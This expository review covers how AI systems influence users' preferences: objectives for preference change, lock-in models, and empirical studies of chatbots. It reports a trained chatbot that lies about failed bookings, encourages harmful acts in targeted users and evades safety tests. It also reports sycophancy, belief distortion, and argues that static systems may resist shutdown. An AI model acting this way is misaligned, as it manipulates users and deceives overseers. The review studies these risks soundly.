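A designer could remove the incentive for this influence by cutting the horizon to five steps or extending it to sixteen. In a more contrived case, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps. So the right horizon depends on the details of each kind of influence, and a system that talks to people about everything will be able to influence them in many ways at once.

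It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, each time picking the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen. They add that real recommenders are more complicated.

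### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, perhaps a better choice of U would avoid the problem. The table lists the eight candidates and what an AI would do under each in two cases. In the first, Bob starts with his original preferences. In the second, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from one of Parfit's examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

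| Objective | Which preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Converts him | Keeps him writing until the last step, then lets him stop |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
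| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | All of them, and none may rate the result below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

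The real-time objective lets the person living through each moment judge it. Besides converting Bob, it can override a wish that every version of a person shares. Suppose someone's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while their influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Each self prefers inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, constant inaction scores 50. Influencing the person on every step but the last scores 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. The system therefore chooses influence, against both selves' preference, because the influenced self scores both options higher. The objective counts both selves' points equally, as Pettigrew's weighted sum did when it ran into trouble.

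The final objective relies on the reasonable idea that people judge best in retrospect. It gives the system even more freedom, because the person's original protest doesn't count. With a horizon of a single step, it favours converting Bob, since the converted Bob will look back on the conversion and score it at 100. In Derek's stranger case, the system keeps him writing against his will and then lets him stop, so that he recovers his old ambition just in time to approve of his years as a poet. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed a similar test, on which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a nudge can pass this test by manipulating the person's later judgement.

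These objectives resemble existing methods. A recommender that learns from clicks comes close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training language models on human comparisons comes close to the final objective if each word counts as a step, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If each whole answer counts as a step, it comes close to the myopic objective. These matches are loose and assume, among other things, that the system's data reveal the state of mind of whoever is giving feedback, and that everyone's preferences change by the same rules. Annotators also often judge conversations they took no part in, so the model's incentive is to influence the annotator first, and the user only indirectly.

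### Protecting what someone first wanted

The initial objective counts only the preferences people began with. The idea that this leaves a system no reason to change people's preferences is wrong in two ways.

The first problem is lock-in. A therapy chatbot that maximises a user's initial preferences will encourage any unhealthy patterns of thought the user endorses at the start, even if the user would later have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will express the same preferences again.

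Carroll and colleagues also describe a robot that helps someone play the cooking video game *Overcooked*. The player cares about the score and about serving soup, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the player wanders past the onions, picking one up would help the score but would also give them a taste for handling onions. A robot with the initial objective therefore has a reason to block the way. (With the real-time objective, it might block the plates instead until the player learns to love onions, because each soup needs three of them and so offers more to enjoy.)

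The second problem is that fulfilling a person's original wishes can itself change the person. Derek's assistant gives him the life he asked for, and living it makes him hate it. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. If the system makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three and drink two. By his original preferences, his score rises from −1 to a perfect 0. By his new preferences, it is −5, because he is worried and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the story is implausible, but it shows that scoring by the original preferences, θ₀, rewards whatever produces the outcomes they favor, even if it also changes the person's preferences and no matter how unhappy the person becomes.

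The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This allows for the ordinary changes that come with growing up. But Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if left to himself, so the system still makes him one. The objective also can't count improvements that people would make only with help, though helping people make such improvements is the purpose of a tutor or therapist.

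The privileged objective uses one state of mind as the judge throughout. Idealised preferences are the best-known version. The result is fine if the designer chooses the right state of mind, but how to choose it is the original problem. Even with a good choice, the person may not come to resemble the judge, as Derek's case again shows.

### When inaction is the only safe choice

The other three objectives try to limit influence. The constrained objective forbids it, letting the system maximise real-time scores only if the person's preferences develop as they would have done anyway. In most of the examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. The myopic objective is less strict but also less safe, because a system following it leaves Bob alone but serves clickbait and makes Derek a poet.

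The eighth objective is the most original. Instead of forbidding influence, it allows only influence that nobody could object to. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when R_θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

So no version of the person may think they would have been better off without the system. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every θ and better according to at least one.

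The objective works best in cases like Taylor's. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would then prefer whichever career the system had promoted, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. The objective therefore allows either career and rules out inaction as inefficient, so the system should act. It doesn't specify which career to promote, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly between people might help here.

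Most disagreements between a person's selves are harder to resolve than Taylor's. The original Bob objects to every showing, so a system that needs every self's approval can only do nothing. The more a person might change, the more possible selves have a veto, and giving one to every reachable self includes selves that only manipulation could produce. Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system can do nothing of unambiguous value, perhaps nobody should build it. That seems right for Bob's system but too strict for a therapist, because a patient starting therapy may see the therapist's best work as a betrayal.

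The test also depends heavily on what counts as inaction. For a social media feed, inaction might mean showing posts in order of time, showing them at random or closing the platform, and researchers have used all three as baselines. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Inaction isn't neutral for an assistant that handles someone's requests either. If Alice asks for a burger and her assistant does nothing, it has refused her request, which is what her January self wanted. The test protects a harmful situation as much as a good one. Bob's conspiracy-theorist self scores inaction as the worst possible outcome, but a self can object only to a policy it scores below inaction, so this self can never object to any policy.

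### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues argue that a ninth objective wouldn't succeed where these eight fail, at least if it depends only on the model's mathematical structure. Suppose Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

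Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no U that depends only on this structure can give the correct answer in both cases.

A fair objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that a complete description would include it. It could record, for example, that Bob probably ends up with false beliefs and Diana doesn't. It could also record whether each of them can still stop the process, which is Ammann's test. Bob and Diana take no actions in the current model, so any power they have to resist could appear only in the probabilities of change. Their reward functions also can't directly score a move from one state of mind to another, so the model has no direct way to show that the tired Diana would welcome becoming energetic but not obsessed. Keswani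 and colleagues likewise conclude that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model would help, but doubt that anyone could write down every relevant fact for a system that deals with politics, hobbies and holidays all at once.

They use tiny examples and assume that the system already knows every reward function and exactly how people change. They argue that this assumption makes the result stronger, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Small examples are enough to show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, whose preferences may be harder to change than Bob's.

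Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI system might make acceptable trade-offs even if no optimal one exists. People help friends and children through changes of heart without a theory of whether the earlier or later self's preferences should take priority, and they usually do it in ways that everyone finds acceptable. Societies also hold elections even though it is mathematically impossible for any voting rule to have every desirable property. Their suggestion is plausible, but a friend who helps Alice isn't maximising anything. Most of the failures above come from maximising a reasonable-sounding score, so a system that aimed for acceptable results would probably need a limit on how hard it optimises as well as a better score.

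### A reason to live as a number

Each reward function turns everything a person wants into one number per step. So it can't represent someone torn between law and the clarinet, and it can't mark any desire as categorical. Suppose a system could talk a novelist out of her taste for window seats, or out of caring about the novel she lives for, and the scores before and after happened to be the same. The model would treat the two changes alike, as it does with Bob and Diana, although the second might take away a reason for her to go on living.

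Giving the novel a very large number doesn't solve this. Under the real-time objective, that number counts only while she cares about the novel. Once she stops, the system counts only her new contentment. The initial objective would keep counting the novel, but it would also keep counting the window seats.

In this model, U can protect the projects she names, because it can depend on the whole history and so can rule out the system weakening her attachment to them. But the reward functions don't identify those projects.

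### Adding layers, beliefs and limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but object that its most cautious objective is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This is slightly overstated, since inaction always passes the first half of the test but can fail the second, as it does for Taylor. Carroll and colleagues themselves share the practical complaint that the objective would often recommend doing nothing.

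Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to govern it instead of eliminating it. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They also track the person's beliefs separately, and distinguish what the system does from how designers have set up the interaction. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

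- The layers of preference must not conflict too much over time.
- The person must not look back on the result with too much dissatisfaction.
- The system may shift preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape what they want.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

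The limit on beliefs is the most useful addition because it could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It might also rule out the way the assistant soothed Alice, if it did so by telling her that her diet was harmless. The limit on dissatisfaction is weaker because, like the final objective, it uses the person's preferences at the end, so a fully converted Bob would satisfy it.

The limit on influence needs a measure. Let π₀ be the baseline policy and d a measure of distance. Influence at time t is

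Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

The measured influence, Δ(t), must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum must stay within a total budget. The baseline needn't be inaction. For a teaching system, it could be what a human tutor would do, which avoids some of the difficulty of defining inaction. But comparing averages can miss influence. Suppose someone is at 0 on a political scale from −1 to 1, and a system has an even chance of driving them to either end. Their average position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use compares all the probabilities and would count this as influence.

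Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open the distance measure, the caps, the baseline and how to divide preferences into layers, and say that these choices involve value judgements. Their identity layer comes closest to Williams's ground projects. It would at least let a system treat a lifelong commitment differently from a craving. But Kanwal and Tran sort desires by how long they last and how they guide behaviour, so the identity layer could include a lifelong commitment that isn't something the person lives for.

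### Lock-in without anyone planning it

In the cases so far, a system changes people or holds them in place because doing so raises its score. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe how lock-in could happen without any such incentive. In their model, each member of a population has a personal assistant that learns the user's values. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would suit current conditions best. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture and the user:

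M(next) = M + λ(V − M)

Meanwhile the assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength α, and experience pulls the user towards E with strength w. Neighbours and chance also have an effect. Leaving those two out, the user's values change by

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant's picture is always slightly out of date, so a pull towards it is a pull towards the user's past. If conditions change at a steady speed v, these equations imply that the user eventually trails behind them by a constant distance:

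lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, someone without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 raises the lag to 0.4. If the assistant learns three times as fast, the lag falls to 0.2. In this model, an assistant that follows its picture of the user more closely holds the user back more, unless it also updates quickly.

Users may not notice when they and their assistant have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people rely on an assistant more when its picture matches their own values, so these users will keep trusting it.

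Much of this assumes that there is a best set of values for the times and that people do well to follow it. Tomašev and colleagues say they mean this as a measure of how well people fit their circumstances, not as an ethical ideal, and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. If conditions came to reward cruelty, the model would also classify a user whose assistant kept reminding them of who they used to be as lagging behind.

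## What do AI systems do to the preferences of the people who use them?

Bob and the user who lags behind the times are mathematical models, and real people may not change as easily. Researchers have looked for evidence that training rewards a system for influencing people, that a system can shift what real people want, and that systems in everyday use do this on a large scale. In simulations, training clearly rewards influence. Systems can readily change real people's minds about things they hardly care about, and over a few weeks can slightly change whom they prefer to confide in. There is much less evidence that systems in everyday use cause large-scale shifts.

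### Training on thumbs-up

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings instead of paying annotators. To find out what this might teach it, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case. It learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

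- **Therapy.** Users tempted by drugs, theft or violence rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
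- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users approved of harmful answers. Even when just 2% did, the chatbot learned to identify those users by their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

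Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they were 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. But in the booking setting, filtering led the trained model to replace its lies with attempts to talk users out of booking, which are harder to detect.

This is good evidence about what training can reward, but not about how people change. The tempted users already felt that way before the chatbot said anything. Only the advice setting resembles the theorem about influence, because there the chatbot gained from changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. The theorem also suggests that planning further ahead makes influence more rewarding. But when the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm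 compared with one or two steps, though the training was unstable.

### Do real users reward it?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

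The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave much lower ones and often expressed regret. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage influence that people notice and regret, but encourage influence that they don't notice. But the data can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

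The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind that developers use in training, which is closer to real training than the simulated therapy sessions are. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't change the share of harmful ones much, which suggests that training with this reward model would neither increase the behaviour nor remove it.

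People often choose to be flattered. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, affirming whatever they thought, one was neutral, and one challenged them. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

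The answers people prefer also depend on how the question is worded. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people preferred a model's original answers when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose a retrained model's answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

### Choosing a book

The largest shift in any of these experiments was in a small purchase, the choice of an e-book. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers each chose one from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Accuracy in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, and is set to zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

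| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

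Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference. The instruction to persuade did, and warning people about it barely helped.

Afterwards, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues rightly conclude that persuaded participants valued their books as much as anyone else did. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so most had no strong preference to begin with.

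When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest may have grown attached to the book by choosing it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after picking it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can create a preference in people who hardly had one, but reversing an existing preference may be much harder.

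### Whom people confide in

Four randomised trials looked at how talking to a chatbot affects people's views on whether to discuss their troubles with a friend or a machine, and their habits in doing so. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a language model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, compared relationship advice from chatbots that had information about the user with advice from one that had none.

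| Trial | People and length | What changed | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 for 28 days | After personal conversations, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% | After non-personal conversations, it stayed about the same (20.2% and 19.0%) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | With the sycophantic chatbot, people's preference for friends and family over AI as advisers was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than with the neutral one | Time spent with others, feeling understood by them, and intellectual humility |
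| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Warmer models left people wanting future AI companionship more, by 5.8 points out of 100 | Emotional health and social health |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for five days | People took less of the personalised chatbots' advice in the first session | Closeness to the chatbot, acceptance of impossible suggestions, and regret about sharing information |

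These effects are small. Across all the conversation topics in the study by Shi and colleagues, the share of people who said they would turn to a human about personal issues fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers didn't check whom people later confided in. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained after dropouts and exclusions, and those who enjoyed the daily conversations may have been more likely to stay.

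Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. According to the published counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI to begin with, so talking to an AI raised the share by only about 2 points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. The comparison is rough because the question beforehand was about one particular experience and the question afterwards was about future ones, but most of the gap seems to come from people who warmed to talking to a human, perhaps because the strangers were less judgemental than they had expected.

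In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The researchers had preregistered this measure, but only as exploratory.

*LLMs as Oracles* compared a sycophantic chatbot with a balanced one over three weeks. People's use of the sycophantic chatbot to answer subjective questions about their own lives increased significantly. The increase with the balanced chatbot was smaller and not statistically significant. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so these results don't show that sycophancy caused the larger increase.

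### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues measured how much people enjoyed a chatbot separately from how much they wanted more of it. In the first conversation, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended and, after a month, were keener to seek out AI companionship. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the warmer models had no detectable effect on how keen people were to seek it out a month later.

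About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer model instead of a colder one. Another 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, which could simply mean that they had found something good. Wanting also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

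A developer who looked only at ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people go on enjoying a warm model, and one who counted returning users might mistake habit for satisfaction. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes he didn't. The trial can't show how many of these people were like him, because it didn't measure whether they approved of wanting more.

After the month, people who had used the warmer models were also slightly more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100.

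### Regret, and changes nobody regrets

To study chatbot use outside trials, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential to take over moral judgements or personal decisions even less often. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

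Actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

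The researchers found no conversations in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements. But their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully taken on new values would see nothing to complain about, just as Bob is pleased with his conversion. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that such changes are rare.

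The estimates are also rough because a language model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. Among the conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

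Some users took potentially life-changing steps, such as ending a relationship or moving house. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But someone can change jobs on a chatbot's advice without changing what matters most to them.

These studies measured beliefs, purchases, whom people turn to, and how much they wanted a chatbot's company, but not whether AI changed what people live for. A long trial could ask people to name the projects they live for, once before they start using an assistant and again after a year with it. Ratings of broad goals, like those in the Berkeley study, can miss the loss of a single project.

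### Do opinions narrow?

The assistants that Tomašev and colleagues modelled held each user back separately. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a whole population could get stuck together. Suppose n people are each trying to estimate some quantity from their own noisy observations, and all of them consult the same AI. The AI learns from their opinions, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. They treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

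n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is roughly how much a piece of evidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. When it is above 1, recycled evidence grows faster than new observations arrive, so chance errors in the first few observations determine what the group concludes. With 100 users, the group still finds the truth when the weights are 0.1, which gives exactly 1, but not when they are 0.11, which gives 1.21.

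The condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group. People also check facts, and an AI can learn from sources other than its users. In the researchers' simulations, 100 copies of a language model consulted an "authority" that summarised their views, and they converged on an extreme position on all four topics, though people might not change their views as readily.

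Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, though results on other measures were less consistent. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

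The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they think. If someone stops asking ChatGPT about religion but keeps asking about politics, their messages become less varied even if their views haven't changed. An answer may take time, since reviews of research on recommender systems still haven't settled whether those systems create echo chambers.

### Agents that remember

Personal agents could have more influence than the chatbots in these trials, because they act for one person over long periods. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything", and each has its own cloud computer. They compete with Meta's Muse, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026) reports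 that they became available to $20-a-month subscribers in December. In an early review, *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees describes using one more and more within days, though that's only one person's experience of a new product.

How an agent stores and updates its record of what someone wants determines whether it acts on that person's current preferences or on past ones. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to testing this, although its chatbots only gave advice. Some chatbots used a fixed summary of a questionnaire that the user had filled in before the study. Others used a summary of earlier conversations, which the researchers updated after each day. The updated summary can reflect a user's change of mind, but it also records any change that the chatbot helped to cause.

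Neither kind of memory made people feel closer to the chatbot or regret sharing more. All the groups felt closer to it as the days passed, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing, so repeated use seemed to matter more than personalisation. After five days, people whose chatbot had no memory or remembered their conversations were less comfortable asking other humans for advice than they had been at the start. For people with the questionnaire-based chatbot, comfort with asking friends and experts didn't change. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot may have seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test that explanation.

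Memory made little difference to most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues too. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect, but another study they cite found that messages were more persuasive when matched to people's psychological profiles.

An agent that shops and makes bookings can also influence people by what it leaves out. OpenAI says users are always in control of their Dots, and its safeguards include permissions and approval of actions. An approval step would let Alice cancel a burger order, but it wouldn't show her the restaurants that her agent never suggested because of something she told it in January.

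## What could an AI be aligned with instead of a fixed set of preferences?

An assistant that manages someone's affairs for years may have to help them give up something they lived for. Suppose Ruth has spent nine years writing a history of the fishing town where she grew up. The book is a ground project in Williams's sense, and her assistant has made time for it by keeping her mornings free, booking visits to the county archive and turning down invitations. Then she tells the assistant to cancel the archive visits and stop keeping her mornings free.

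She could have come to give the same instruction in several ways. She may have lost interest slowly, thought about it for a year and decided she would rather spend the time with her grandchildren. She may have had a bad fortnight and a curt letter from a publisher. Or the assistant may have talked her out of the book, because its training rewarded it for keeping users content and she cheered up whenever it told her the book could wait.

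Researchers have suggested letting the assistant's target change as a person's preferences change, updating the target at intervals, replacing it with standards for how an assistant should behave, or recording more about the person's values than a preference ranking does.

### Following people as they change

"The assistant should want what Ruth wants" is ambiguous. A photographer who wants a picture of the world's tallest building may have a particular skyscraper in mind, or may want whichever building is tallest. If someone later builds a taller one, the photographer needs a new picture only in the second case. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about the description).

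Static alignment takes the *de re* reading. Developers find out what people want at the time of training, and the system pursues those things from then on. Dynamic alignment takes the *de dicto* reading, so the system pursues whatever people want at the time it acts. An assistant statically aligned with Ruth's wishes of nine years ago would keep working for the book after March and treat her instruction as an obstacle, while a dynamically aligned one would cancel the visits.

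The obvious argument for dynamic alignment is that people should be able to change their minds. Dynamic alignment also makes mistakes easier to fix. If people want to correct a system or switch it off, a dynamically aligned system has a reason to let them, while a static one may have a reason to resist, because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goals. A static system that millions of people use could hold back changes in a whole society's moral views as well as in one person's plans. Some people argue that AI should follow human values because they improve over time. That improvement is debatable even for societies, and it doesn't hold as a rule for individuals, since Ruth won't necessarily have better values at seventy than she had at sixty.

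Static alignment suits simple goals that nobody should be able to change. Suppose a system has to warn people away from buried nuclear waste for thousands of years. Most people who wanted to change that goal would be confused or malicious. But future people would need to change the language of the warnings, so it makes sense to fix only a very narrow part of the goal. A static system also doesn't have to work out which of Ruth's several present wishes to follow.

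A dynamic system needs a steady supply of information about Ruth. She can tell it what she wants, or it can infer this from her messages, her location, her browsing history and perhaps her tone of voice. Signals that show she is tired of the book may also show that she is depressed, or has fallen out with her sister. She might not want her assistant to know that she is losing interest before she has admitted it to herself. Checking less often would protect her privacy, but the assistant would then act on older information.

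Both kinds of system can also have a reason to influence her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth has an even chance of finishing the book, an outcome she would score at 10, while the assistant would be certain to succeed if it tried to turn her into a contented gardener who scores her life at 8.

| Whose wants set the score | Ruth keeps working on the book | The assistant turns her into a gardener |
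| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth at the start | 5 | 0 |
| Ruth at the end | 5 | 8 |

A static system does better if her preferences never change, so it has an incentive to hide anything that might change them, such as news of a rival book. A dynamic system that tries to maximise her satisfaction does better if she becomes a gardener. The recommender converted Bob for the same reason.

One answer is that an AI could care about what a person wants the way a friend does. A friend who says "I'll go wherever you'd like to go" about dinner doesn't then try to make the other person like the nearest café. That is the right attitude, but none of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared expresses it satisfactorily.

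Dynamic alignment therefore works well if Ruth has thought it over for a year. If she is discouraged, an assistant aligned this way would obey her too quickly, and if the assistant itself talked her out of the book, it would still treat the result as what she wants now.

### Updating the target at intervals

Today's language models are partly static because training fixes their general standards, and developers have to retrain them to change those standards. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) illustrates the danger by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on AI had succeeded, and that everyone now relied on a system with their mid-century values. Retraining whenever values shift would prevent this, but collecting preferences and training large models are expensive, so developers would be tempted to put it off.

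Freedman's method does the expensive part once and makes later updates cheap. It has three stages.

1. **Personal reward models.** From a large set of comparisons by many people, developers learn a few scoring functions that everyone shares, v₁ to v_K, and a separate set of weights for each person. A person's score for an answer is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K. Adding someone new means learning only K weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough.
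2. **A jury.** When a request comes in, the AI drafts several possible answers. A selection of the personal models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. **Adaptation.** Later, developers put a small selection of the original questions to new participants. They learn the new participants' weights, leave the scoring functions alone, and add the new models to the jury.

Since nobody has preference data from the future, Freedman tested the method on an imaginary past. The scoring functions were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire. Freedman chose weights by hand to represent people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The 16th and 21st centuries each had a majority and a minority, while the 20th was evenly split. The table gives the average weights of two of these groups and the ratings of two answers to whether the law should punish blasphemy.

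| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16th-century traditionalist's weights | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 21st-century progressive's weights | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "Yes, it defiles the whole realm" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "No, words injure nobody" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

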